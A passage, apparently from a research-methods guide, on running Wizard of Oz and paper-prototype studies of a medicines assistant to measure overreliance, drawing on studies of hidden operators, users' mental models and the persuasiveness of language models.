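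Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, compared how people spoke to an android called ERICA when it ran by itself and when a hidden operator ran it. With an operator, the share of participants' utterances that contained laughter rose from 2.4 to 4.0 percent in casual conversations and from 0.5 to 2.5 percent in practice job interviews, and people gave more listening signals such as "mhmm". But their utterances were longer with an operator in the casual conversations and shorter in the interviews, so a team can't correct for the operator with a single adjustment. The operators also spoke in their own voices through the robot's speaker, whereas the automatic version had a synthetic voice, so some of the extra laughter may be a response to a human voice.

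Neither comparison measured whether people accepted wrong answers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closer because it measured trust and compliance. The model and the human operator had the same instructions, and participants believed both were people. Compliance was 46 percent with the model, significantly higher than with the operator, and participants trusted the model more. If this carried over to the medicines assistant, a person playing the AI would make overreliance look lower than it would be with a live model. It is far from certain that it would carry over, because the study simulated romance scams, which rely on winning people over with friendly messages. A card the team wrote in advance also leaves the operator much less room to be more or less persuasive than a model.

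### Visible or hidden

When participants can see the operator, they aren't misled into thinking a machine is responding, but they may react to the person instead of the assistant. Researchers have tested how much this matters by keeping a person in control of the system throughout and varying what participants know about the operator.

In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), 29 adults played Connect 4 against a computer while a robot on their side suggested moves. The robot told one group that a human was controlling it, claimed to another that it was fully autonomous, and told a third nothing about who controlled it. In the second of three rounds, all its suggestions after the first were second-best moves, and the team was bound to lose. People followed this weaker advice less when the robot had claimed to be autonomous than when it had said nothing. In the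 third round, when the advice was good again, they followed it less when the robot had said a human was controlling it than when it had said nothing.

Both times, people were more willing to follow the robot when it did not mention its operator. Contrary to what one might expect, admitting the operator and claiming autonomy did not have opposite effects. Both differences were only just statistically significant, with about ten people in each group, and the difference over all three rounds combined was not significant. Ratings of the robot's likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly either.

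The robot's statements about itself also had little effect on what people believed. Only 3 of the 11 participants whose robot said it had an operator thought afterwards that a person had probably controlled it, compared with 4 of the 9 whose robot said it was autonomous. A team that tells participants about the operator should therefore still ask what they believed.

In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues reminded some of their 33 participants that a person was operating the robot. These participants saw the control room, and the operator came in before each task to adjust the robot. The researchers told the others that the robot acted by itself. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they showed the robot their ID, followed its instructions for feeding a cat or joined it in a dance. Of four kinds of trust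 rating, only sincerity differed, and people rated the supposedly autonomous robot as more sincere. With 16 or 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on behaviour.

The difference was much larger when the adviser seemed to be a person rather than a machine with a person behind it. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) had 48 people answer 20 questions about wilderness survival by text chat. Half chatted with COCCO, supposedly a chatbot, and half with Hugo, supposedly a human researcher. In both cases a person sent the messages, following the same script. Participants changed their answer 63.7 percent of the time when COCCO contradicted it and 31 percent of the time when Hugo did. When the contradiction came without a hint, they changed it half the time for COCCO and 12.8 percent of the time for Hugo.

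Participants also treated Hugo more like a colleague, sending him 75 messages justifying their answers, against 4 for COCCO. If a visible facilitator has a similar effect, participants will argue more and accept less than they would with the finished product, and the session will understate overreliance. But Hugo also took about 12 seconds to reply, compared with about 2 for COCCO, and his wording was more varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from believing he was human.

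A visible operator is much simpler and good enough for a first look at confusing wording or missing sources. When the team wants to count how many of the AI's mistakes participants accept, it should at least move the operator out of sight. The participant can write her question on a slip and pass it behind a screen, and the operator can pass back a printed answer. She may know that someone is there, but she can't read the operator's face. Concealing the operator's involvement entirely probably comes closer to ordinary use, but it means deceiving her.

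### Spoken or written, fixed or improvised

If the product will answer in text, the participant should read the answers herself. A facilitator who reads them aloud has to choose a tone for every sentence and can easily make a wrong "yes" sound like a question. If the product will speak, the team can record the answers in a synthetic voice beforehand. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, a hidden operator played such recordings in a set order, so every participant in a condition heard the same words in the same robotic tone.

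Improvised answers suit the conversation better but vary from one participant to the next. Seven of the 20 people Schlögl and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira, 2026) compared several levels of operator freedom with 25 users and five novice operators, who discussed ethical dilemmas through a robotic head. In the most restricted version, operators saw a transcript and pressed buttons for prewritten lines. In the freest, they wore a headset and talked. Users preferred the freest version, but it was the most demanding for the operators. The most restricted version produced the longest silences.

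A fixed script is better for testing overtrust, even though users enjoy improvised replies more, because improvising makes the assistant seem to have the operator's warmth and common sense. The team can shorten the silences before scripted replies by arranging the cards well.

Even when a script limits the operator's replies, the operator can still understand everything the participant says. Riek found that 90.7 percent of the robot experiments limited what operators could produce, but only 11 percent limited what they could recognise. An operator who hears the participant mutter "the one for my blood" knows that she means warfarin, whereas an assistant that takes typed questions would never receive the remark. Showing the operator only the written question removes this advantage. Rejecting loosely worded questions as well would be a mistake, because current models understand most of them.

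### How the operator gives the game away

Khadpe and colleagues hired five customer-support workers to play their travel assistant. The researchers trained the workers in practice conversations, gave them template replies and told them to say they had no information on anything outside their database. Even so, 13 participants suspected they were talking to a human, most of them because of a typing error or a slow reply. The researchers excluded these 13, which left 140.

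Suspicion was more common when operators wrote freely. In Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, eight students with an hour's training improvised as customer-service chatbots for 179 people. Of these, 21.2 percent strongly suspected a human and 5.0 percent were certain. They mentioned tone, humour, spelling errors and emojis. The conversations took place before ChatGPT. Jokes and emojis would probably arouse less suspicion now that chatbots produce both, but a misspelt word is still a strong clue.

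At the other extreme, *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) used short, pre-programmed dialogues. Afterwards, 63 of 64 participants named the source the researchers had intended, human or AI. They may partly have been repeating what they had been told, but a fixed script gives people less to be suspicious about.

Signs that reveal which answer is wrong do more damage to a test of overtrust than signs that reveal a person is answering.

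| Sign | What it can do | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Long or uneven pauses suggest a person. A longer search for wrong cards marks them as wrong. | Keep the cards in order of use and wait the same number of seconds before every answer. |
| Typing errors | The participant suspects a person or thinks the assistant is careless. | Print or paste every answer, including the fallback. |
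| Tone | A doubtful voice warns her, and a warm one reassures her. | Use written or recorded answers. |
| Glances | The facilitator looks at the leaflet or at her slip when the card is wrong. | Sit beside her, slightly behind, and look at the notes. |
| Rescuing | "Are you sure?" or "You can check, you know" turns an accepted mistake into a checked one. | Allow only the phrases on the sheet, and log any others. |

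Rescuing is the hardest to suppress, because a decent person would step in when somebody is about to combine ibuprofen with warfarin. The facilitator will find it easier to stay quiet knowing that the debriefing will correct the answer. Keeping the facilitator unaware of which cards are wrong is safer still. A colleague can put the cards in numbered envelopes, and the operator can pass them on unopened. Khadpe and colleagues similarly kept their operators unaware of which description each participant had read. Envelopes work less well if the facilitator knows the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer, as a pharmacist would in this example.

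If a rescue happens anyway, the team should exclude that decision from the overreliance rate and report the exclusion. The team should also agree in advance that if the participant mentions she really takes both medicines, the facilitator will stop playing the AI and immediately give her the correct information.

### The wish to please

Participants often try to work out what a researcher hopes to see and then provide it. Psychologists call the cues they use "demand characteristics." Someone testing a new assistant may think a good participant uses its advice, especially if the facilitator seems to have built the assistant.

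Amiot and colleagues considered this explanation for their own result. People chatting with COCCO might have assumed that the study was about the chatbot and that they were supposed to follow it. The researchers rejected this explanation because people who followed COCCO more felt that they had scored worse. That reason is not convincing, since people can follow advice to be cooperative while believing that it hurts their score. People who met Hugo had more reason to think that the study was about them, and may have kept their own answers to look independent. The wish to make a good impression could therefore have widened the gap by leading people to follow COCCO more and Hugo less.

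Participants may also assume that a researcher would not mislead them. If a card calls a dangerous combination safe, a participant may accept it because she trusts the organisation running the test not to give her bad medical advice. She would not have that assurance at home, so her acceptance in the session would partly measure her trust in the team.

A third of the participants in the wilderness study, 9 with COCCO and 7 with Hugo, remarked that the assistant might be leading them to wrong answers. The assistant had contradicted them whether or not they were right, which made a trick easier to suspect. A participant in a medicines session who starts looking for planted mistakes will probably catch more of them than she would at home.

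The team can weaken these influences but not remove them. The facilitator can say that somebody else designed the assistant, if that is true, or at least that criticism is as useful as praise. The participant can put her decision slips in a box instead of handing them over. In the interview, the facilitator can ask what she thought the team wanted to find out and whether she would have done the same at home. Participants' answers won't let the team correct the overreliance rate, but they can show that several people accepted the warfarin card only because they trusted the people in the room.

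### Deception, consent and false advice

A hidden operator deceives participants about who is answering. Nasir and colleagues note the objection that people often learn the truth only at the end, if at all. They suggest that some studies may not need to hide the operator, because they found only limited differences. Their sample of 29 participants is too small to establish that hiding the operator makes no difference, but the result still gives teams some reason to justify the deception.

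Letting participants see the operator avoids deceiving them about who is playing the AI, but cards with wrong answers still deceive them about medicine. Because both kinds of deception are a concern, the team should have an ethics committee review its plan, or someone outside the project if it has no committee.

Labat and colleagues offer a usable model for consent. They first gave participants a letter saying that they would chat with autonomous agents, and at the end gave them a second letter revealing the human operators and the study's real purpose. Participants then had seven days to withdraw their data. A team can be more open by writing in the consent form that it has simulated parts of the assistant and will explain how afterwards.

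Warning participants that some answers are wrong would protect them best, but it would also put them on guard. A reasonable compromise for medical topics is to ask participants not to act on anything from the session until they have gone through it with the facilitator. The team should also ask beforehand which medicines they take and remove any cards about those medicines. These precautions make the decisions feel less real, but a more realistic test does not justify risking serious harm to a participant, such as bleeding.

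The facilitator begins the debriefing by explaining who produced the answers and why. Participants have to finish their final ratings before then, because the explanation could change how they rate the assistant. Nasir and colleagues cite a study in which children rated a robot as less intelligent after learning that a person had controlled it.

The facilitator then lays out every wrong card the participant saw, including the ones she rejected, next to the right answer and its source. To check whether the correction has worked, the facilitator asks her to say in her own words which combinations are unsafe. She takes home a sheet with the right answers and a pharmacist's number, and the facilitator keeps the wrong cards. Anyone who leaves early gets the same correction. Someone who accepted several wrong answers may feel foolish, so the facilitator should explain that the team wrote them to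 be believable.

### A checklist for judging a session

Someone reading another team's report can ask:

- Who produced the answers, and what did participants believe about it?
- Did the team train the operator, hold trial sessions and count the operator's errors?
- Who decided which answers would be wrong, and did the facilitator know which they were?
- Did right and wrong answers arrive at the same speed and in the same tone?
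- What did the facilitator say when a participant hesitated or went off script?
- How many participants suspected a person, and do the results change without them?
- What might have made agreeing with the assistant seem like the polite thing to do?
- Did every participant leave with the correct information?

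## Finding out what users think the assistant can do

A participant decides what to ask the medicines assistant, and how to phrase it, before she has seen any of its answers. If she writes "ibuprofen warfarin", she is probably treating it as a search engine. "I'm on warfarin and my back hurts, what can I take?" suggests that she expects advice. If she writes only "Can I take ibuprofen?", she may believe that the assistant already knows her prescriptions. If so, she would assume that a general "yes" took them into account and see no reason to check it.

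Paper prototypes are probably most useful here, because a team can learn what users expect of the assistant before a model exists. The facilitator can show the welcome screen, hand over five blank cards and ask the participant to write down what she would ask the assistant in the coming week. This takes about ten minutes, and the team doesn't need to write any answers.

### What programmers asked a simulated assistant

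Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan (2021), in *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues*, hired 30 professional programmers to write code with an unfamiliar software library, a collection of ready-made functions. The programmers were not allowed to open the library's documentation, but for 90 minutes they could send written questions to "Apiza", supposedly an advanced AI. Six hidden operators took turns playing Apiza.

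Some programmers typed bare keywords such as "Allegro play sound" (Allegro was one of the two libraries). Many avoided pronouns, perhaps because they doubted that Apiza would know what "it" meant. The researchers saw these as habits from search tools and other virtual assistants. But programmers also expected things that no search engine of the time could do. One made up a variable and asked whether a condition using it would be true when somebody pressed a key. Another assumed that Apiza remembered its previous message and asked, "what is buffer in that code sample?"

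The researchers also classified everything the programmers wrote. In about 80 percent of it, the programmers were asking for information or suggestions, and over 40 percent was about how to do something with the library. A similar count for the medicines assistant might show that people mostly ask what to take for a headache, although the team had prepared for questions about pairs of drugs.

The researchers had told the programmers that Apiza could hold an "organic, natural-language conversation", so some of these expectations came from the introduction. The sessions also predate ChatGPT, and today's users have different habits. Because the programmers could not consult the documentation, the study shows little about which answers they would normally have checked. Facilitators can observe this in a paper session by leaving the leaflets on the table.

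### Four ways to draw out a mental model

Asking participants questions shows what they expect, but rarely why. In a workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list many methods for studying users' mental models, including the four below. They warn that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. A team should therefore use at least two methods and report the results of each separately.

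In a think-aloud task, the participant says whatever goes through her mind as she reads a card and decides what to do. The facilitator first demonstrates with an unrelated task, such as finding a train time, and afterwards says only "keep talking" when the participant falls silent. The most useful remarks are about the assistant, such as "it must have my records". Because talking may change her decisions, the team should use extra tasks for thinking aloud and leave those tasks out of the overreliance rate.

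**Predicting the next answer.** The participant reads a question and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that the assistant will answer it correctly. The facilitator then shows her the assistant's answer to a different question and asks for a new estimate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used this procedure in a large survey. The result is a simple difference:

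Belief change = estimate after − estimate before

Suppose a participant gives the assistant a 60 percent chance of correctly answering a question about taking grapefruit juice with simvastatin. She then sees its answer about warfarin and raises her estimate by 20 points, to 80 percent. The facilitator should also ask why, because the team can learn what rule she is using from a reason such as "it knows about blood thinners, so it must know about heart pills."

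The facilitator tells the participant, "A friend is going to use this tomorrow. Tell her what it's good for, how it gets its answers and when she shouldn't believe it." Follow-up questions should reuse the participant's own words, such as "You said it looks things up. Where?" This brings out beliefs about how the assistant works that the participant might never mention otherwise. She may also invent a theory because somebody asked for one, so the team should look for signs of the same belief in what she did.

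**Sorting tasks.** The participant sorts a dozen cards, each naming a task, into piles marked "would trust" and "would check". The cards should include tasks the answer deck doesn't cover, such as working out a child's dose or counting tablets in a photograph. The facilitator then asks which card was hardest to place and what would move it to the other pile. The piles are easy to count, but a participant who says she would check may not do so. The team can compare her "would check" pile with how often she turned over a source card.

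To measure how users' beliefs change over a session, the team can add a short quiz. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had participants rate their confidence in the same statements before and after using a chatbot, because interviews alone can't quantify the change. Those statements were about a programming task, but the team could use the same format for statements like "The assistant knows which medicines I take."

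Storyboards are useful for situations that take too long to act out. In Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Enhance AI Interactions Through User Trust*, design students describe showing people scenes in which an AI agent makes mistakes while phoning customer service. Participants generally forgave a wrong date but held both the agent and the organisation behind it responsible for an invented policy clause.

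Participants can infer from most of these exercises that the assistant can be wrong. Someone who has just filled a "would check" pile may then check more than she otherwise would. If the team also wants to measure an overreliance rate, it should run the exercises after the last decision that counts toward the rate, or with different participants.

### Coding what participants say

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, identifies four kinds of belief that researchers look for: how a system behaves, how it works inside, what it resembles, and in what ways it is like a person. These make a workable set of codes. It also helps to note where each belief seems to come from. In this invented excerpt, a participant is explaining the medicines assistant to her imaginary friend:

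> "You just ask it like you'd ask the pharmacist. It knows I'm on warfarin, because I put that in my first question. I think it looks things up in the official list, so I'd go with what it says about taking two tablets together. I'd ring somebody about my daughter's dose instead of asking it. The one on my phone makes things up sometimes, but this is a medical one."

| What she said | Belief | Kind | Apparent origin |
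|---|---|---|---|
| "like you'd ask the pharmacist" | It understands ordinary questions, and perhaps has a pharmacist's judgement. | Resemblance | Unclear, so ask |
| "It knows I'm on warfarin" | It remembers earlier questions and uses them. | Behaviour | An earlier card, or another chatbot |
| "looks things up in the official list" | Its answers come from a checked source. | Inner workings | Unclear, since no card mentions a list |
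| "I wouldn't ask about my daughter's dose" | It is less dependable for children. | Behaviour | Perhaps general caution about children |
| "makes things up sometimes, but this is a medical one" | General chatbots invent things and specialised ones don't. | Behaviour | Her phone's assistant, plus this product's medical label |

Two people should code the transcripts separately, record how often they agree, and resolve any disagreements. Eberhart and colleagues had one researcher do the coding and discuss doubtful cases with another, so they could not calculate how reliable the codes were. The team should count the participants who express each belief instead of the remarks about it, because one talkative person could make a rare belief look common.

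The codes are more useful when compared with the decision slips. If five of the six participants who believed in an official list never turned over a source card, and the two who didn't believe in one did, the team has a plausible explanation and a simple remedy, which is to show the source on each answer. The team should not try to describe one typical user, though. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that people held conflicting models of information-seeking dialogue systems, and that the validity of those models affected how well the interaction went.

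### Beliefs people bring and beliefs the design creates

A team needs to know which of participants' beliefs about the assistant come from its own design, because it can rewrite its welcome screen but can't change what participants have learned from other products. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), for example, one participant liked what a new assistant proposed to do, but her experience with earlier AI systems made her doubt that it could do it.

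The travel-assistant experiments by Khadpe and colleagues show how much a one-line introduction can matter. Participants read that the assistant was "modeled after" one of four characters, or read no such description. In earlier ratings, people had judged a trained professional to be competent and warm, a shrewd travel executive competent but cold, a toddler warm but not competent, and an inexperienced teenager neither. Participants rated what they expected, planned a trip from Montreal by text chat, and then rated the experience. Hidden operators wrote all the replies.

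| Average rating out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The more competent characters raised expectations and lowered later ratings, although the service was the same. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. But participants were more willing to cooperate with the warm characters (4.23 against 3.85) and chatted with them about four minutes longer.

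A second experiment with 120 people used five warm characters of increasing competence. Willingness to keep using the assistant was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler had a substantial advantage. In a third experiment, 80 people read a description but never used the assistant. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.50 for the others. A company therefore has a commercial reason to promise competence, even if its users end up less satisfied.

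These experiments measured satisfaction, not whether people accepted wrong answers. The operators also performed at a human level, so the modest descriptions undersold a good service. If the assistant had often been wrong, describing it as competent might have led people to believe its mistakes or to give up on it sooner.

The group that read no description is the best evidence of the beliefs participants brought with them. Before the chat, this group expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as the 3.10 among those who read about a competent character. Participants had evidently arrived with high expectations, which the toddler and teenager descriptions lowered and the professional and executive descriptions barely raised. These figures are from 2020, so a team today would need its own group without an introduction to find out what people now expect.

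The way a system is introduced can also affect how much people rely on it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, opening, conclusion and explanation of how models learn. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a follow-up with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

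A team can use the same design for the medicines assistant with two introductions:

- "Your personal medicines expert. Ask me anything."
- "I look up the leaflets for the medicines you name. I can't see your medical records, and I can make mistakes."

A third group sees only the product's name. The comparison then has four steps:

1. Each participant sorts 12 tasks into "would trust" and "would check" for the AI product she already uses most.
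2. She opens a randomly assigned envelope containing one of the introductions or just the name.
3. She sorts the same tasks again, this time for the medicines assistant, before seeing any of its answers.
4. All groups go through the same deck, with an operator who doesn't know who read what.

Suppose participants who see only the name trust the assistant with 7 of the 12 tasks on average, those who read the "expert" introduction with 7.5, and those who read the "leaflets" introduction with 4.5. The "expert" introduction has added only 0.5 tasks, while the "leaflets" introduction has removed 2.5. Participants' trust in the assistant for the other 7 tasks comes mostly from something other than the introduction, although the product's name may account for some of it. The first sort can help explain this trust, because it shows how much participants trust the AI they already use.

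The two introductions differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which sentence made the difference. To find that out, the team has to change one thing at a time. To test an interface feature such as a source line, it keeps the introduction the same and prints the line on the answers for only half the participants. Step 4 then shows whether a change in belief also changes what people do. The team should also test any promises in the product's advertising, because Google PAIR's guidebook chapter *Mental Models* warns that talk of "AI magic" can lead users to overestimate a product.

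Eight participants are too few to measure such differences. Khadpe and colleagues calculated that they needed 25 participants per description, and Chen and colleagues had more than 110 per group. With so few people, the reasons they give while sorting are more useful than the averages. But the comparison needs no live model, so a team can run the first three steps with a larger group in a few minutes each.

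### What repeated use changes

Beliefs about an assistant also change as people use it. Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, followed nine families for four weeks as they used "Nova", a simulated family wellness assistant, in a group chat. The families had an hour-long session every week and could also write between sessions. Three researchers produced each reply. One put the request to ChatGPT or Gemini, a second edited the result, and a third adapted it to what the family had said before and sent it.

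At first, the families tried all sorts of requests to find out what Nova was good for. One family went from house-hunting to holiday plans to potty training within 20 minutes. By the end of the second week, the families had worked out what Nova could do and were joking with it, calling it "he" or "she", and asking it questions about itself. When different researchers took over the role of Nova in the fourth week, participants noticed the change in style and were concerned.

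A single session would have caught only the early experiments and missed how the conversations became harder to follow as families added topics and returned to old ones. Johnson and colleagues add that families often credited Nova with intelligence or intentions even when its replies were inconsistent. Eight of the nine families never asked for human help unprompted, but they accepted seven of the researchers' nine offers of it. Users of a medicines assistant may therefore take a long time to ask for a pharmacist if the assistant doesn't offer one.

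The study doesn't establish that familiarity leads to overtrust. All the families had household incomes above $125,000, and the researchers did not report how often families accepted wrong answers. A team could test for the effect with a paper prototype by holding three short sessions over two weeks, with the same proportion of wrong-answer cards each time, and repeating the sorting exercise. If participants move tasks from "would check" to "would trust", their trust has grown although the assistant is no more reliable.

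Nova also illustrates how people can form a false model of an assistant from staged answers. Three people edited the assistant's replies and fitted them to the families' history, which a finished product might not do as well. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), users of AI agents formed their mental models mainly from the results they saw, because the interfaces gave few clear cues. In a paper prototype, the team writes those results. The fallback card, for instance, may teach a participant that the assistant detects requests it can't handle, but the product may not do so. Sorting before the first answer and again after the last helps show which beliefs she picked up from the cards.

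### How people generalise from one answer

A mental model can be judged accurate or inaccurate only against a real system. The belief that the assistant checks a user's other medicines, for example, may be true of one product and false of another. Researchers can record this belief in a paper session, but they have no finished assistant to compare it with.

The same is true of the rules people use to predict an assistant's performance. Vafa and colleagues used their before-and-after estimates to collect 18,972 examples of people applying such rules, with questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, was unlikely to affect what they expected in arithmetic. When they did see a connection, a computer program could partly predict how their estimate changed. Wrong answers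 were more likely to change people's minds than right ones.

These rules work fairly well for people, whose abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus can usually add. But a model's capability is jagged, so success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on an easier or similar one. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which Llama-2 70B answered a question correctly, people became more confident in it, and it then failed another question. It solved a problem about income and saving but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

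People may not give up such rules easily. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged what would be difficult for a language model by what is difficult for people.

A more capable model can make the problem worse when mistakes have serious consequences. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers, using a program trained on the survey to estimate those expectations. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, but worst (0.379) when misplaced confidence counted 99 times as much, although the best model then scored only 0.392. These models are now outdated, but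 Kelly and colleagues found inconsistency in the best current ones, so such expectations can still be wrong.

Suppose seven of eight participants become more confident about the grapefruit question after seeing a right answer about warfarin. Their rule seems to be that an assistant that knows one drug interaction knows the others. How often the rule fails is a separate quantity:

Failure rate of the rule = cases with a right first answer and a wrong second answer ÷ cases with a right first answer

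The rule does little harm if the finished assistant gets the second question right in 99 of every 100 such cases, but if it gets only 80 right, the rule fails 20 percent of the time. The paper session would look the same either way, because the team wrote the assistant's answers. The session can still show which questions participants treat as related, and those pairs are worth trying on a live model.

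## What acceptance of wrong answers in a session shows

Suppose five of eight participants accept a wrong card about combining two medicines. The leaflets and source cards are within reach, but none of the five looks at either. The team can conclude that the design permits overreliance, because nothing in the wrong card's wording or layout led these participants to check it.

One such participant is enough to support this conclusion, however often the finished assistant will be wrong. The conclusion doesn't hold if she had no way to check the answer, or if something outside the design, such as a nod from the facilitator, explains her decision. Her acceptance also doesn't show that the design caused the overreliance, because she might have believed the same sentence on a website. To show that the design was the cause, the team would need to test a second version, such as one with a source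 line on each card, and find that participants accept fewer wrong cards without rejecting more right ones.

The rate of acceptance is much harder to interpret. A rate of five in eight does not predict how often users will accept wrong answers from the finished product, and even a rate of none in eight would not rule out overtrust. Blanchard and colleagues note that few studies have yet directly examined how people handle an AI adviser's false answers in real settings, so a team has little basis for using the session rate to estimate the rate in actual use. The available experiments show that acceptance can change severalfold depending on conditions that the team sets, sometimes without thinking about them.

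### Whether participants learn the right answers

One such condition is whether participants find out that they were wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text chat and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the fifth question it always argued against the participant's own answer.

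In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, they switched to the model's answer 95 percent of the time if the model had been right on all four earlier questions, 80 percent if it had been right on two, and 61 percent if it had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, 128 students never saw the right answers, and the model's record made little difference. They switched 90, 88 and 89 percent of the time, respectively.

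The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not, and gave about half of them a one-line hint instead of the conversation. This time, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who gave up their right answer for the wrong one.

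| Type of advice | Right answers shown? | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who never saw the right answers did not learn to distrust a model that had misled them four times. The difference between 38 and 48 percent is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes a model more persuasive.

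On the first four questions, students who disagreed with the model and never saw the right answers switched to its answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when it was wrong. But resisting some wrong answers didn't make them warier of the next one. A participant who rejects a wrong card may therefore trust the assistant as much as before. This also suggests that staging far more mistakes than the product would make distorts the result less if nobody confirms the mistakes during the session.

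Before the first session, the team should decide whether to reveal the right answers to participants during the session, based on what users of the product will find out. Someone given the wrong Sunday opening time for a pharmacy will find out on arrival, but someone wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may feel fine for days and never connect a later bleed with the assistant. For most questions about medicines, the facilitator should therefore keep the right answers for the debriefing. For a product whose mistakes soon become obvious, the facilitator can reveal the answer after each decision, and the team can report decisions made before the first revealed mistake separately from those made after it.

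The percentages won't transfer to a medicines assistant. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for right answers, and they told the model to be as persuasive as possible, whereas an ordinary assistant makes its mistakes by accident. Acceptance also depended on how sure people were beforehand. Students who had not seen the right answers accepted the wrong answer in conversation 89 percent of the time when they were unsure and 44 percent when they were confidently right. A team could roughly double its overreliance rate by choosing questions people have no firm opinion about.

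### Why cards probably understate a live model's influence

Across the third experiment, 42 percent of students gave up their right answer after a conversation, and 17 percent did after a hint. Each hint consisted only of the words "The correct answer is" followed by an answer. A card that also gives a reason probably has an effect somewhere in between, but it can't respond to a participant's particular doubt.

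Conversation also helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. Among students who disagreed with the adviser and never saw the right answers, right hints persuaded 25 percent and wrong hints 32 percent on the first four questions, compared with 81 and 48 percent for conversations. A deck of very short cards could therefore make participants seem harder to persuade and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would be with the product.

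In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. The 263 people making the decisions were adults recruited online, and they saw the right answers. They ended on the adviser's answer 83 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 percent with a person. The gap was wider for wrong answers. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, they ended on it 63 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 33 percent with a person.

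The human advisers were least convincing when they had chosen the right answer themselves but had to argue for a wrong one. They succeeded only 26 percent of the time. A facilitator who knows that the warfarin card is wrong and improvises a defence of it is in the same position. Using a prepared follow-up card, with text copied from a model's output, avoids much of this problem.

The researchers did not tell participants who the adviser was. People with a human adviser guessed no better than chance whether it was a person, and their guess made no significant difference to whether they gave way. The gap between GPT-5 and the human advisers therefore seems to come mainly from what each wrote. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics and general principles. In the wilderness experiment by Amiot and colleagues, people wrote both advisers' messages, but participants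 still followed the supposed chatbot more than the supposed human. A facilitator who hands over short, home-made answers may therefore reduce acceptance both because participants can see a person and because of how the answers are written. Neither experiment used printed cards, so a team can expect its acceptance rate to be too low but can't calculate by how much.

### Stakes and time pressure

Participants in a paper session know that nobody will swallow a tablet, but a series of experiments with guide robots gives reason to doubt that they would be more careful if the danger were real.

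Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of a maze on a computer screen, with or without a robot guide. In one version, participants had to imagine an emergency they would survive only by getting out in time. Of the 60 people whose robot had taken a roundabout route or stopped in the wrong place, about half chose not to use it in a second maze. Only 1 of the 30 whose robot had gone straight to the exit made that choice.

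An earlier version offered a $1 bonus for speed instead. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that use of the robot in that version fell by only 30 percent after a failure, even though people said they trusted it less. Some explained that a poor guide was better than none. The imaginary danger made people more cautious than the bonus did, so a small cash bonus may do little to make a paper session feel serious.

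The researchers then tested a robot in a real building. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and four colleagues ran a Wizard of Oz study, with a hidden researcher controlling the robot. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The robot led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. With some, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers were inside the conference room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

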